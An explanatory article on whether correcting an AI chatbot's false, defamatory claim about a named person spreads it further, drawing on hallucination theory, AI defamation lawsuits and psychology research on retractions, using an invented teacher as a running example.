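# When correcting an AI model's false claim about a person spreads the claim

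## How a correction can carry the claim it corrects

AI chatbots sometimes make false statements about real, named people, including that a person committed a crime. A correction, meaning any message that says an earlier claim was false, is hard to write without repeating the accusation and linking it to the person's name again. Newspapers faced this problem long before chatbots. The repetition sometimes does harm and sometimes doesn't, and much of the disagreement about its effects comes from people measuring different things.

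In an invented case, a parent types the name of her son's new maths teacher, Nora Vell, into a chatbot and asks who she is. The chatbot answers that Vell teaches at a secondary school and falsely adds that a court convicted her of fraud in 2019. The parent mentions this to Vell, who complains to the chatbot's company. The company has roughly four remedies.

The company can have the chatbot issue a denial, a correction that only negates the claim, such as "Nora Vell has no conviction for fraud." If the denial appears only in the parent's chat, its only reader is someone who has already read the accusation. If the company has the chatbot add that line whenever anyone asks about Vell, people who wanted to know which subject she teaches will learn that there was an accusation.

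It can publish a retraction, a correction from the source that made the claim. Vell may well want one, since she can show it to her head teacher. But suppose the chatbot gave the false answer to three people and a local newspaper reports the retraction. Most people who connect Vell with fraud will then do so because of the retraction, which also puts her name and the word "fraud" on a web page that any search engine can find.

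An output filter can block the person's name. This is a rule outside the model that stops an answer when a listed name or phrase appears. The filter doesn't repeat the accusation, but it also blocks true answers about Nora Vell and anyone else with her name. Users who see a chatbot stop at one particular name may also wonder why.

It can also try unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Of the four options, this seems the least likely to spread the claim, because nobody has to read anything. But there may be no data to remove, depending on how the chatbot came to make the claim.

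### Where the false claim comes from

A model can generate the claim from patterns it learned in training, even if no document states it. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) explains that language models produce text by predicting the next most likely word. If much of the text that gives a teacher's full name is court reporting, a model could plausibly continue a sentence about Vell by mentioning a conviction.

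In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the statistical reason for such errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not retained a person's birthday cannot work it out from other people's.

Their argument links generating statements to the easier job of sorting them. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random plausible falsehoods, and let the model sort the pile by counting a statement as valid whenever the model assigns it a high enough probability. A model that sorts badly must also generate badly:

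$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

err is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is negligible for birthdays. Under a related bound, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong after pretraining if 20% of those facts appear exactly once in the training text.

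Vell is that sort of person, appearing perhaps in one school newsletter. An open question about who she is has few true answers and a vast number of plausible false ones, so the inequality is informative. On the yes-or-no question of whether she has a conviction, the ratio of true to false answers is 1 and this inequality guarantees nothing (Kalai and colleagues treat true-or-false questions separately). The theory predicts errors but not that they will be accusations, though some of the plausible errors about a teacher are defamatory.

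Later training could teach the model to say it doesn't know. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so developers who optimise for those scores end up rewarding guesses.

The other route is retrieval, in which an AI system searches for documents and bases its answer on them. The system can get the documents wrong. For example, a newspaper may have named Vell as a witness at someone else's fraud trial, and the system may have confused the witness with the defendant. Lawsuits already allege errors like this. Eugene Volokh, in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), quotes a ruling that let James Keene's suit against Google go forward. Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited a Wikipedia page for criminal accusations that the page did not contain. According to Moody's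 *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), a Munich court found that AI Overviews had mixed up two publishers with disreputable companies and drawn connections that were not in any of the linked sources.

The two routes call for different repairs. If the system misread an accurate newspaper report, deleting the report from the model's training data would not fix the misreading. If the model made the claim up, no training document accuses Vell of fraud, so unlearning has no obvious target. The company could remove what the model has learned about her, but a model with less information about a person does not automatically decline to answer, and on Kalai and colleagues' account, the model invented the claim because it had too little information to begin with. A published retraction does not affect a model answering from memory until someone trains a new version on text that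 includes it, though a system that searches the web can find the retraction as soon as the page is indexed.

### Who reads the correction

A correction is useful to people who saw the claim. The parent believes something false about Vell and would go on believing it if no one corrected it.

A standalone correction is one that reaches a reader who never saw the original claim, so that reader learns of the accusation from the retraction. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, identified corrections of entirely novel claims as the one situation where repeating a falsehood to refute it might still do damage. The audience that never saw the claim is unusually large when a chatbot made it. A newspaper's correction reaches roughly the readers who saw the error, but a chatbot makes its false claim to one user at a time, in private, so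 almost any public correction will reach more people than the claim did.

The remaining readers are AI systems, which retrieve the retraction when someone asks about Vell or are trained on text that includes it. People seldom overlook the "no" in "no conviction", but language models are less reliable with negation. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana report that models still struggle to reason about negated statements and often misinterpret them. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim found that models struggle to detect false content when the text contains negations. Both papers study negation in general, so they give reason to worry that a model will misread Vell's retraction but don't estimate how often that would happen.

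### Four things that "spreading the claim" can mean

Amplification can mean that more people know of the accusation (reach), people believe it more (belief), people like Vell less (liking), or AI systems repeat it more often (repetition). A correction can increase one of these effects and reduce another, so each needs a separate comparison with what would have happened without the correction.

A public correction's effect on reach is the difference between the number of people who heard the accusation and the number who would have heard it over the same period had the company published nothing. Nobody can observe the second number for a single case, but a company could approximate it by comparing people whose cases it corrected in public with similar people whose cases it corrected in private. Most people instead compare counts from before and after the correction.

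The best-known example is of that kind. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued the photographer Kenneth Adelman over an aerial picture of her house, one of thousands he had taken to document erosion along the Californian coast. According to Adelman's court filing, which Techdirt's *Twenty Years Ago Today* (2023) reproduces, the picture had been downloaded six times in the preceding three and a half months, twice by Streisand's attorneys. In the month after the suit made the news, it drew about 420,000 views, according to Wordorigins's entry *Streisand effect*. Downloads and views are different measures, but the increase is so large that the difference hardly matters.

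Mike Masnick coined the name "Streisand effect" later, in Techdirt's *Since When Is It Illegal To Just Mention A Trademark Online?* (2005), a post about a beach resort that wanted its name off a website of urinal photographs. His point was that something almost nobody would have looked at "is now seen by many more people". That describes only how many people see something. Streisand's house was real, so nobody had to decide whether to believe in it. A Streisand effect in Vell's case would mean that more people had heard of the accusation, though all of them might think it false.

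Most of the confusion is about belief. Suppose researchers split readers into four groups and ask each whether Vell committed fraud. Both Vell and the figures below are invented.

| What the group read about Vell | Readers per 100 who think she committed fraud |
|---|---|
| Nothing about fraud | 5 |
| The accusation | 60 |
| The accusation, then the denial | 25 |
| Only the denial | 5 |

Among readers who saw both the accusation and the denial, 25 in 100 still think Vell committed fraud, compared with 5 in 100 of those who read nothing about fraud. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect: people who saw a false claim and its correction still rely on the claim more than people who never saw it. This harms Vell, but the denial didn't cause the harm; it reduced the figure from 60 to 25. A correction has a backfire effect when its readers believe the false claim more than they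 would have without reading the correction. Here, that would mean a figure above 60 among people who saw the accusation and then the denial, or above 5 among people who saw only the denial.

Many experiments cover only part of this table. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, a paper on corrected misinformation, describes the standard laboratory design, in which one group reads a false claim and then a correction, and a control group reads neither. This design can show that belief remains after a correction, but not that the correction raised it, because no group reads the claim without a correction. In the first experiment of *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022), all 365 participants read that flammable materials had caused a warehouse fire, and three of the four groups then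 read some form of correction. The corrected groups mentioned the false cause less often than the uncorrected group, which counts against backfire. The experiment could not show how much influence the claim still had after correction, because every participant had read it.

Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) ran all four conditions in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*. In one of their invented news reports, which resembles Vell's case, a football club leaves out its star player. Some versions blame a failed drug test, and some have the club's chairman deny it. Their second experiment, with 604 people and other reports, shows both halves of the distinction. In tests straight after reading, a correction reduced reliance on the false claim by a standardised effect of 0.89, which is large by the usual conventions. People who had read both the claim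 and the correction still relied on the claim more than people who had read only the correction, by 0.37. Those reports concerned flight delays, a server crash, a house fire and a car crash, not anyone's guilt, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a teacher and a fraud charge.

A retraction's total effect depends on the size of its audience as well as on belief per reader. Suppose 200 people saw the accusation against Vell and all of them read the retraction. On the invented figures, the number of believers falls from 120 to 50. But suppose the retraction also reaches 20,000 people who hadn't heard the accusation. If it raises belief among them by one percentage point, it creates 200 new believers and leaves Vell worse off than before. An experiment with a few hundred readers would be unlikely to detect a rise that small. So a finding of "no significant backfire" settles whether the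 retraction did more harm than good if it reached about as many people as the claim did, but is weaker evidence if it reached a hundred times as many.

A denial can make people like someone less even if they don't believe the claim it denies. The parent may fully accept that Vell has no conviction and still ask for her son to join another class. Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, found across three experiments that negative political information continued to shape attitudes after a correction had effectively discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. A survey that asked only about belief would have missed this. But the finding doesn't show that the correction itself made attitudes worse. To show that, researchers need the same four groups, with a question about Vell instead of the one about fraud. The people who read no denial should also read something neutral about her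 of the same length, since any notice about a stranger leaves some impression.

Testing whether a correction leads AI systems to repeat a claim means comparing how often a system links Vell with fraud when it can find the correction and how often it does so when it can't. One answer proves little, because answers can vary. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three birthdays for one man. Before-and-after counts for a single name are also weak evidence, because companies keep changing their systems in the meantime. A better test would use many invented people, publish denials about half of them, and ask the same systems the same questions about everyone. Lawsuits can't provide this kind of comparison. Keene's amended complaint, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), alleges that false statements about him kept appearing until at least late September 2026,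 some sixteen months after he first complained. Proving this would show that his complaints did not stop the statements, but not that they produced more of them.

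## Why a denial can leave an accusation standing

The parent in the invented case may read "Nora Vell has no conviction for fraud", understand it, believe it, and still feel uneasy about the new maths teacher a month later. Psychologists have at least five explanations for this. Her memory fails in some of them, while in others she remembers correctly but draws a conclusion from the fact that somebody bothered to deny the accusation. Whoever writes the denial needs to know which explanation is right, because a wording that helps under one can be useless under another.

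### The detachable "not"

Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985), in *The Transparency of Denial*, proposed that people store a denied claim along with a separate tag marking it as untrue. The parent would remember "Vell, convicted of fraud" with "not true" attached, and if she forgot the tag, she would remember only the accusation.

In one experiment, 92 students received false feedback about a task. Some learned that it was false before the task and others only afterward, but the feedback swayed estimates of performance in both groups. The students warned beforehand never believed the feedback, so its effect on them can't be explained by reasons they thought up while believing it. The result shows only that telling students the feedback was false didn't cancel its influence; it doesn't show that they forgot it was false.

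Wegner and his colleagues allowed two exceptions. A denial should work if the reader can convert it into an opposite, such as "not guilty" into "innocent", and store that without a tag. A denial should also do less damage to someone the reader knows a lot about. Vell's colleagues have years of other facts about her, whereas the denial may be the only thing a new parent knows about her.

Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, tested the exception about opposites. Their participants read descriptions such as "Tom is not a tidy person" and then judged whether a behaviour fitted. Even counting only correct answers, people were quicker to reject "Tom's clothes are folded neatly in his closet" than to accept "Tom forgets where he left his car keys", apparently because "not tidy" had made them think of tidiness.

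A second experiment, with 224 people, separated traits that have an obvious opposite (warm and cold) from traits that don't (responsible, romantic). For traits with an opposite, the pattern reversed, and people responded faster to behaviour that fitted the denial. When they tried to recall the descriptions after a five-minute distraction, they forgot the "not" in 38% of cases for traits without a ready opposite and 14% for traits with one. For example, they remembered "not responsible" as "responsible".

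People forgot a lot in five minutes, but these were dull facts about a dozen strangers, and an accusation of fraud is more memorable. The practical difficulty is that "convicted of fraud" has no everyday opposite, though "clean record" probably comes closest.

If this explanation is right, the harm should grow with time and fall mainly on readers who have forgotten the "not". The explanation would be doubtful if readers who could still repeat the denial accurately distrusted Vell as much as those who couldn't. Its defenders could then cite the reaction times that Mayo and colleagues measured, which suggest that the denied idea comes to mind even in people who have understood the denial. But that is a claim about associations, and it could be true even if readers never forgot the "not".

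### The missing cause

A second explanation is that people make sense of an event by building a mental model of what happened and why, and a denial can remove the cause without supplying another. As Prike and colleagues describe the theory, people find an incomplete model uncomfortable and may keep using the discredited cause because it completes the story. In the warehouse experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers, for example, the correction doesn't change the fact that the building burned down, and something must have started the fire.

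The same could happen to the reader of a standalone correction. Someone who sees only the denial in the football report that Prike and colleagues used needs an explanation for the absence, and the failed drug test is the only possible cause they have heard of.

"Nora Vell has no conviction for fraud" leaves nothing unexplained, because the conviction wasn't explaining anything. But suppose Vell had left her previous school in the middle of term, and the school announced that her departure had nothing to do with missing money. Parents would then wonder why she left, and missing money would be the only possible reason anyone had mentioned.

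A chatbot's false claim also needs an explanation. A parent who wonders why a chatbot would accuse someone of fraud in particular may decide that there must be some truth in it. "The system confused her with the defendant in a trial where she was a witness" would explain the claim, if it were true. If the chatbot invented the claim, the only honest explanation may be "Language models sometimes generate false statements", which explains less.

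The theory predicts that a denial will work better if it also gives the true cause, and researchers have tested this in experiments on wording. It also predicts that a denial will do little harm if it leaves no event unexplained. If denials did equal harm whether or not they left an event unexplained, that would count against the theory. In any case, the theory can't be the full explanation, because people misremembered "Tom is not responsible" even though it leaves no event without a cause.

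### Familiarity without the details

Perhaps the parent stores both the accusation and the denial but goes wrong when she tries to remember them. Psychologists call this selective retrieval. In Prike and colleagues' version, a fast, automatic memory process responds to familiarity, while a slower one recovers details such as who said something and whether it was true. The parent sees Vell's name, finds that "fraud" seems to go with it, and never recalls the details.

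People also tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A denial that repeats the accusation could therefore make it more believable, at least once the reader has forgotten where it came from.

This is easy to confuse with the detachable "not", but one can occur without the other. A reminder that there was a correction should bring the denial back if the parent stored it and merely failed to retrieve it, but should help less if the "not" has gone from her memory. Under the tag theory, "Vell is innocent of fraud" would also help because it gives the reader an opposite to store, but it still puts Vell's name next to the word "fraud".

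The familiarity explanation predicts that a denial will do more harm with each repetition and as time passes, because people's sense of familiarity lasts longer than their memory for details. If a denial did no more harm after a week than after a minute, that would be evidence against this explanation. Direct tests have mostly failed to find the predicted rise in belief.

Repeating a false claim inside a correction might be harmless. Prike and colleagues point out that naming the claim makes clear what the correction is about, and that having the claim and the correction in mind together may help people revise their beliefs. They also cite Brashier and colleagues, who found that repetition did not make statements seem truer to people they had prompted to consider accuracy. A correction may prompt people in the same way, though the benefit could fade with time.

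### Denials nobody asked for

Suppose a head teacher opens a parents' evening by announcing that Ms Vell has never been convicted of fraud. Parents can become suspicious of Ms Vell just by wondering why the head teacher mentioned it, even if they trust the head teacher completely and remember the announcement correctly.

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on cooperation, and that listeners therefore assume a speaker's remarks are relevant. When a remark seems irrelevant, they look for something that would make it relevant. If someone denies fraud unprompted, the obvious explanation is that somebody suspects it.

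Linguists distinguish between licensed and unlicensed negation. *On the pragmatic licensing of negation* (Xiang, 2020) summarises the idea that a negative sentence is appropriate when it denies something the context has made salient or expected. *A pragmatic account of the processing of negative sentences* (Nordmeyer and Frank, 2014) gives the example of a barista who says the shop has no chai today. This is useful to a customer who always orders chai but odd to one who always orders coffee.

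A denial is licensed if the reader already knows the claim or if the claim comes readily to mind, as a stereotype does, and unlicensed if the claim is new and unexpected. "Nora Vell has no conviction for fraud" is licensed in the chat where the chatbot has just accused her. The same sentence is unlicensed in a reply to the next parent, who asked which subject she teaches.

Nordmeyer and Frank measured how much this context matters to readers. People judged whether sentences such as "Bob has no apples" matched a picture. They were slow to confirm true negative sentences, but the delay disappeared if they had first seen three other boys who all had apples. In further experiments the researchers varied how many of the other characters held the object, and modelled how likely a sensible speaker would be to choose a given description:

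$$P(w \mid r, C) \;\propto\; e^{\,\log(1/|w|)\;-\;D(w)}$$

Here w is the description, r is the person described, C is the scene, |w| is the number of people in the scene whom the description fits, and D(w) is a penalty for extra words. If everyone except Bob has apples, "no apples" identifies him, but if nobody has any, it fits everybody and a speaker has little reason to say it. The model predicts longer reaction times for less likely sentences, and its predictions correlated with measured reaction times at 0.76.

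A reader can reason back from a denial to the circumstances in which someone would issue one. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 teachers have at some time been suspected of fraud, and that schools issue public denials for half of those and for one in a thousand of the rest. That makes 500 denials about suspected teachers and 99 about the others, so a parent who sees a denial can be about 83% confident that someone suspected this teacher. The parent can reach that conclusion while believing the denial, but would be wrong to infer from the suspicion alone that the teacher is probably guilty.

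In the clearest experiment on this kind of inference, Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982, *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*) played students a tape of an interviewer asking a woman about either outgoing behaviour ("What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?") or shyness. Students who heard only the questions, not her answers, rated her extroversion 5.05 on a seven-point scale after the outgoing questions and 3.74 after the shy ones. When the researchers said that the interviewer had drawn the questions at random, the ratings were 4.10 and 4.12.

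So the listeners had been treating the questions as evidence, and stopped when they learned that nobody had chosen the questions for this woman. Noticing the bias didn't protect listeners from it, since in an earlier experiment in the same paper, those who saw the most bias in the questions also drew the most extreme conclusions about her.

Swann and colleagues explain this by Grice's maxim of quality, which would lead listeners to assume that the interviewer knew something about the woman. Their data only partly fit this explanation. Of the 99 students who heard nothing about a fishbowl, 59 said that the interviewer knew nothing about her beforehand, but only 29 thought that the questions were random. Many may have felt that the questions must be relevant to her somehow. Findings from questions about parties also may not extend to denials of crimes, although Wegner's 1981 headline experiments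 suggest that they do.

Thomas and Autry (2024) tested actual denials in *Unlicensed Corrections Violate the Gricean Maxims of Communication* by sending people text messages about the meanings of unfamiliar words. People relied on a wrong meaning more after an unlicensed denial of it than after no information. They suggest that the breach of Grice's maxims caused this. People guessing at an unfamiliar word have little else to go on, though, so the effect could be smaller for a claim that readers can judge by other means.

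Researchers disagree about why unlicensed denials are risky. Autry and Duarte, whose experiments Prike and colleagues later tried to replicate, argued that an unexpected denial takes more mental work and so makes the denied claim more familiar. Prike and colleagues suspect that readers found the denials odd. One of Autry and Duarte's stories said that a table was "not square" when nobody had mentioned its shape, and a reader might well assume there was a reason for saying so. A fishbowl-style test, in which readers are told that a computer picked the denial at random, could separate the two explanations because it would remove the reason for suspicion but leave the familiarity.

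How quickly people take in a "not" also depends on whether the denial has a point. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, recorded the brain activity of 24 readers, looking for a response that grows when a word is hard to fit into the meaning so far. If people first process a sentence without its "not", then "dangerous" should be hard to fit into "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous". It was easier to fit than "safe" in the false version, so readers had taken the "not" into account within about half a second. With pointless denials, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous", the true word was as hard to fit as a false one. People evidently understand a natural denial at once, but they could still forget the "not" later.

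### Distrust of the speaker

The last explanation, unlike conversational inference, applies when the reader assumes that the speaker is not being cooperative. Richard Nixon's "I am not a crook" is the standard example of a denial that listeners took as self-serving. A reader who thinks the speaker would deny the charge whether or not it was true learns nothing from the denial, and one who thinks only guilty people bother to deny a charge will believe it more.

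Prike and colleagues looked for this in their third experiment. In a pilot, people rated their scepticism about several denials from 0 to 10. They were most sceptical of the denials about a city's budget deficit and the dropped footballer, which averaged 6.22, and least sceptical of those about a house fire and a car crash, which averaged 3.2. Another 276 people then read these reports, some with the denial and some without. None of them saw the original claim.

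When people answered in their own words, the doubtful denials increased their reliance on the denied cause. One participant wrote of the deficit that "it is probably due to the sports arena", precisely because the city had ruled the arena out. On rating scales the doubtful denials had no significant effect. Scores for written answers start close to zero, so they can hardly move except upwards, which makes the backfire less convincing. The researchers also varied scepticism by using different stories, so something else about the deficit or the dropped footballer may have affected the results. A cleaner test would attribute the same denial to several speakers.

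If distrust of the speaker causes the harm, the harm should appear immediately and depend on who is speaking. A court clerk's confirmation that Vell has no conviction should not harm her, but the same statement from a company facing a lawsuit might. If both harmed her equally, that would be evidence against distrust but not against conversational inference, because even a court clerk's unprompted statement can make people wonder why anyone asked.

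### The five explanations applied to one sentence

A chatbot or a company's lawyer might cautiously write, "There is no evidence that X was convicted of fraud." This is weaker than "X was not convicted of fraud", and a reader who assumes, as Grice did, that speakers normally say as much as they know will notice the difference. Explanations of why a denial can leave an accusation standing disagree most about when the harm should appear and what would prevent it.

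| Explanation | What the reader does with the sentence | When it should harm X most | What should prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detachable "not" | Stores "X was convicted of fraud" with "no evidence" as a tag, then loses the tag | Weeks later, among readers who know little else about X | A positive statement that is easy to store, such as "X has a clean record" |
| Missing cause | Uses the fraud to explain something else about X | When X has, say, left a job suddenly; otherwise hardly at all | The true reason X left |
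| Familiarity | Finds that "X" and "fraud" go together and doesn't recall the rest | Weeks later, especially after several repetitions | Fewer mentions of fraud, or a reminder of the correction |
| Conversational inference | Wonders why anyone raised it, and why they said only "no evidence" | At once, among readers who had asked about something else | An innocent reason for the denial, or the same line for everybody |
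| Distrust of the speaker | Takes the sentence as self-protection | At once, when the speaker has something to gain | A speaker with nothing at stake |

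## Experiments with readers who had already seen the accusation

The parent who asked a chatbot about Nora Vell has already read the false claim that a court convicted Vell of fraud, so a correction can't spread the claim to that parent. The remaining questions are how much of the harm the correction undoes and whether it ever makes the harm worse.

### The warehouse fire

Most research on this question uses stories about events. Johnson and Seifert published the best-known one, about a warehouse fire, in 1994. *Some misinformation is more easily countered* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) describes the task. People read short messages about the fire, one at a time. An early message reports cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a storeroom. Some readers later learn that the storeroom never held any, while the rest get an unrelated update. Everyone then answers questions such as how the fire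 could have been avoided, and the researchers count the answers that blame the paint or the gas. The questions are indirect because a person can know that the storeroom was empty and still attribute the fire's thick smoke to burning paint.

A correction typically halves the count. People still blame the paint even when they remember and understand the correction. Some of them would have guessed paint or gas without reading about either.

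Nyhan and Reifler (2021) applied the design to a political news story, but it was first used with stories about physical events. If readers keep blaming the paint because they need a cause for the fire, they should find it much easier to drop an accusation that explains nothing, such as the claim that Vell was convicted of fraud.

### John, accused and cleared

Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, found that readers could disregard a retracted accusation. Their participants read a list of things a fictitious university student had done, most of them dull, such as playing social tennis. For some readers, the list also included the claim that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument, and some of those readers later saw a retraction. The retracted accusation affected neither their ratings of his character nor their predictions of his behaviour, even when his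 name suggested a cultural background that people stereotypically associate with domestic violence.

The one exception was that the retracted slap may have affected how people rated the student's face, though Ecker and Rodricks call this evidence tentative. Such an effect would fit the research described in SPSP's *Can we undo our first impressions?*, in which photographs of people often kept producing spontaneous reactions that matched a first impression participants no longer believed. A questionnaire about Vell could miss such a reaction.

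Ecker then worked with Amy Mickelberg and others to find conditions in which an accusation would keep influencing readers after it was retracted. They suspected that readers had easily discarded the slap because it was unrelated to anything else on the list. In four experiments published in 2024, they added a statement that fitted the accusation, but still found no continued influence. However, participants had rated the person repeatedly as they read, which may have focused them on the most recent information, the retraction. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments, reported in *Did he or didn’t he?* (2025), in which participants rated the person only at the end.

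About 300 Americans took part in each experiment. They read 27 statements about "John", supposedly from four of his acquaintances. The thirteenth was the accusation, for example that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife. The fifteenth fitted the accusation, in this case that John and his wife had met with a marriage therapist. The nineteenth was the retraction, "John did NOT have an affair with his best friend's wife". A second group read the accusation without the retraction. A control group read a neutral statement about John in place of the accusation and later saw that statement retracted, so simply seeing a retraction couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

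Participants rated John's likability on a scale from 1 to 7. Their answers to seven other questions about him, such as whether he should be ashamed of his behaviour, produced a score from 0 to 7 for how far they relied on the accusation. The table gives each group's difference from the control group.

| What John had supposedly done | Likability, no retraction | Likability after retraction | Reliance, no retraction | Reliance after retraction |
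|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | −0.74 | −0.15 (p = .161) | +3.69 | +0.23 (p = .084) |
| Kicked his dog in the head | −1.51 | −0.31 (p = .003) | +4.22 | +0.49 (p < .001) |
| Cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree | −0.69 | +0.08 (p = .516) | +3.74 | +0.02 (p = .832) |

John did much better with the retraction than without it every time, so there is no backfire effect here. The retraction also removed at least 88% of the accusation's effect on reliance, compared with the half that is usual for the fire. (The usual figure for the fire doesn't subtract lucky guesses, so the real contrast is a little smaller.)

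Only the dog story still had a statistically significant effect on John's likability after it was retracted. Mickelberg and colleagues wonder whether accusations of cruelty persist more than accusations of dishonesty, though they concede that the slap was also violent and had no significant lasting effect. The size of the original damage may be enough to explain the difference. The dog story reduced John's likability twice as much as the affair story did, and in both experiments about a fifth of the damage remained after the retraction (0.31 out of 1.51 for the dog, and 0.15 out of 0.74 for the affair). That fraction is easier to detect when the original effect is larger. The tree story doesn't fit this pattern, since John ended up slightly better liked than in the control group, but with about 100 readers per group that could be chance.

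### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

The p-value of .161 for the affair means that if the retraction had worked completely, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about 16% of such experiments. The estimate of −0.15 has a standard error of 0.11, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.37 to +0.07. That interval includes full recovery, but it also includes remaining damage half as large as the original, so the result does not prove that the retraction worked completely.

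Researchers use equivalence tests to argue that an effect is absent. They decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Mickelberg and colleagues treated standardised coefficients between −0.1 and +0.1 as negligible. Neither the affair experiment nor the tree experiment passed the test for likability or reliance, because the measurements were too imprecise to exclude effects outside those bounds. The results therefore can't establish whether small effects were present or absent.

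Pooling the three experiments didn't settle whether a corrected accusation still influences readers. The combined estimate was −0.13 for likability, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.09, and 0.25 for reliance, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.52. The low end of the likability interval is slightly worse than the effect that remained after the dog story was corrected. When the researchers added data from their 2024 study, the likability estimate moved to −0.07, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.05. That makes a large average remaining effect unlikely, but an average across stories about affairs, dogs and trees doesn't reliably predict the effect of any one accusation. The researchers also cite meta-analyses by other groups, but only for reasoning about events, where continued influence is well established, so these don't resolve the question either.

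More participants would make a lingering effect easier to detect. Mickelberg and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 244 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of f² = 0.04, where f² is the ratio of the variation an effect explains to the variation it leaves unexplained. The lingering effect of the affair accusation was only about 0.01. Detecting an effect a quarter of the size takes about four times as many people, so each experiment would have needed nearly a thousand. They suggest that the true effect may be very small, in which case studies of the usual size would sometimes find it and sometimes miss it.

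### Politicians and patients

Other experiments, most of them about politicians, have found that the effects of an accusation do outlast its correction. In Thorson's experiments, a fictional candidate was falsely accused of accepting donations from a convicted felon, and attitudes toward the candidate remained damaged after the correction.

Later researchers disagree about the role of party loyalty. Mickelberg and colleagues report that the effect appeared only when the candidate belonged to the party the reader opposed. That would mean the effect comes from partisans' reluctance to give up a good reason for disliking an opponent. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, interpret the same work more narrowly. They say the effect may disappear when the candidate is from the reader's own party and the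 reader has also deliberated explicitly beforehand.

Their own experiments mostly left out political parties. They invented 27 candidates and based each one's story on a real politician who had been falsely accused of misconduct, ranging from bribery to sexual harassment. Participants read a short biography of each candidate and then two mock social media posts. The posts were an accusation and a correction for a third of the candidates, an accusation and a neutral post for another third, and two neutral posts for the rest. The corrections were about as strong as corrections get, because they carried the blurred logo of a news organisation with a verification tick and explained how a misunderstanding or deliberate fabrication had led to the false claim.

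Participants still rated the cleared candidates below the ones nobody had accused. Immediately after reading, the standardised difference was 0.56 in the first experiment (437 people) and 0.50 in the second (517 people). After 20 to 30 minutes it was 0.27 in both, and two days later it was still 0.27 among the 402 people whose ratings the researchers analysed. When participants had to choose between a cleared candidate and a never-accused one, they tended to choose the never-accused one.

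These figures aren't comparable with those for John, because each participant rated candidates of every kind and Cohen and colleagues standardised the gap by how much it varied from person to person. Averaging ratings of nine candidates of each kind also makes a small effect much easier to detect than a single rating of John does.

Cohen and colleagues also checked whether forgetting was responsible by repeating the analysis with only those candidates for whom a participant later recognised exactly which posts had appeared. After two days, participants still rated the cleared candidates 0.34 lower. This counts against the two explanations that rely on failures of memory, the detachable "not" and familiarity. It isn't decisive, because many participants remembered too few candidates perfectly to be included, and someone who recognises a correction in a memory test may not think of it while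 giving a rating. The results for choices between candidates were also weaker under this restriction.

After two days, people remembered accusations better than matching neutral posts, but they remembered corrections no better than the neutral posts matched to them. If this difference grows over time, forgetting could do more harm after a month than it did after two days.

The other positive result comes from a 2024 study in which Mickelberg, Walker, Ecker and Fay described a hospital patient with ambiguous symptoms. Readers were told that the patient had schizophrenia or major depression, and later that the diagnosis was wrong. The diagnosis still affected their view of the patient. A diagnosis can carry a stigma, though it isn't an accusation. The patient's ambiguous symptoms also remained after the retraction, and the discredited diagnosis would have explained them.

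### Why John recovers and the politicians don't

Mickelberg and colleagues point out that John belongs to no group, whereas readers have opinions about politicians and psychiatric patients before the experiment begins. A false claim that fits those opinions may be harder to give up. If so, readers should find it harder to give up a false fraud claim about a financial adviser than one about a maths teacher. The idea fits most of the results, but Ecker and Rodricks tested something close to it with their stereotyped name and found no effect. The readers' own party also made no difference to Cohen and colleagues' results, perhaps because many people expect the worst of politicians in general. None of these studies made the same accusation against a politician, a teacher and a man with no stated occupation, which would be the obvious way to test the idea.

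A claim can also fit what the reader knows about the individual, and the tree experiment is the most informative example. The supporting statement was that John now had an uninterrupted view of the river because his neighbours' tree was gone. That gave him a motive, and the missing tree still needed an explanation. After the retraction, readers' reliance on the accusation was almost identical to the control group's, although the reasoning about the warehouse fire would predict that they would keep relying on it. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that people can easily replace one explanation of behaviour with another because so many are possible, in character or in circumstances.

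The timing of the ratings does not fully explain the results. The dog story had no continued influence in the 2024 study, when people rated John as they read, but it did in 2025, when they rated him once at the end. The affair and the tree had no detectable continued influence in 2025, even though those ratings also came at the end.

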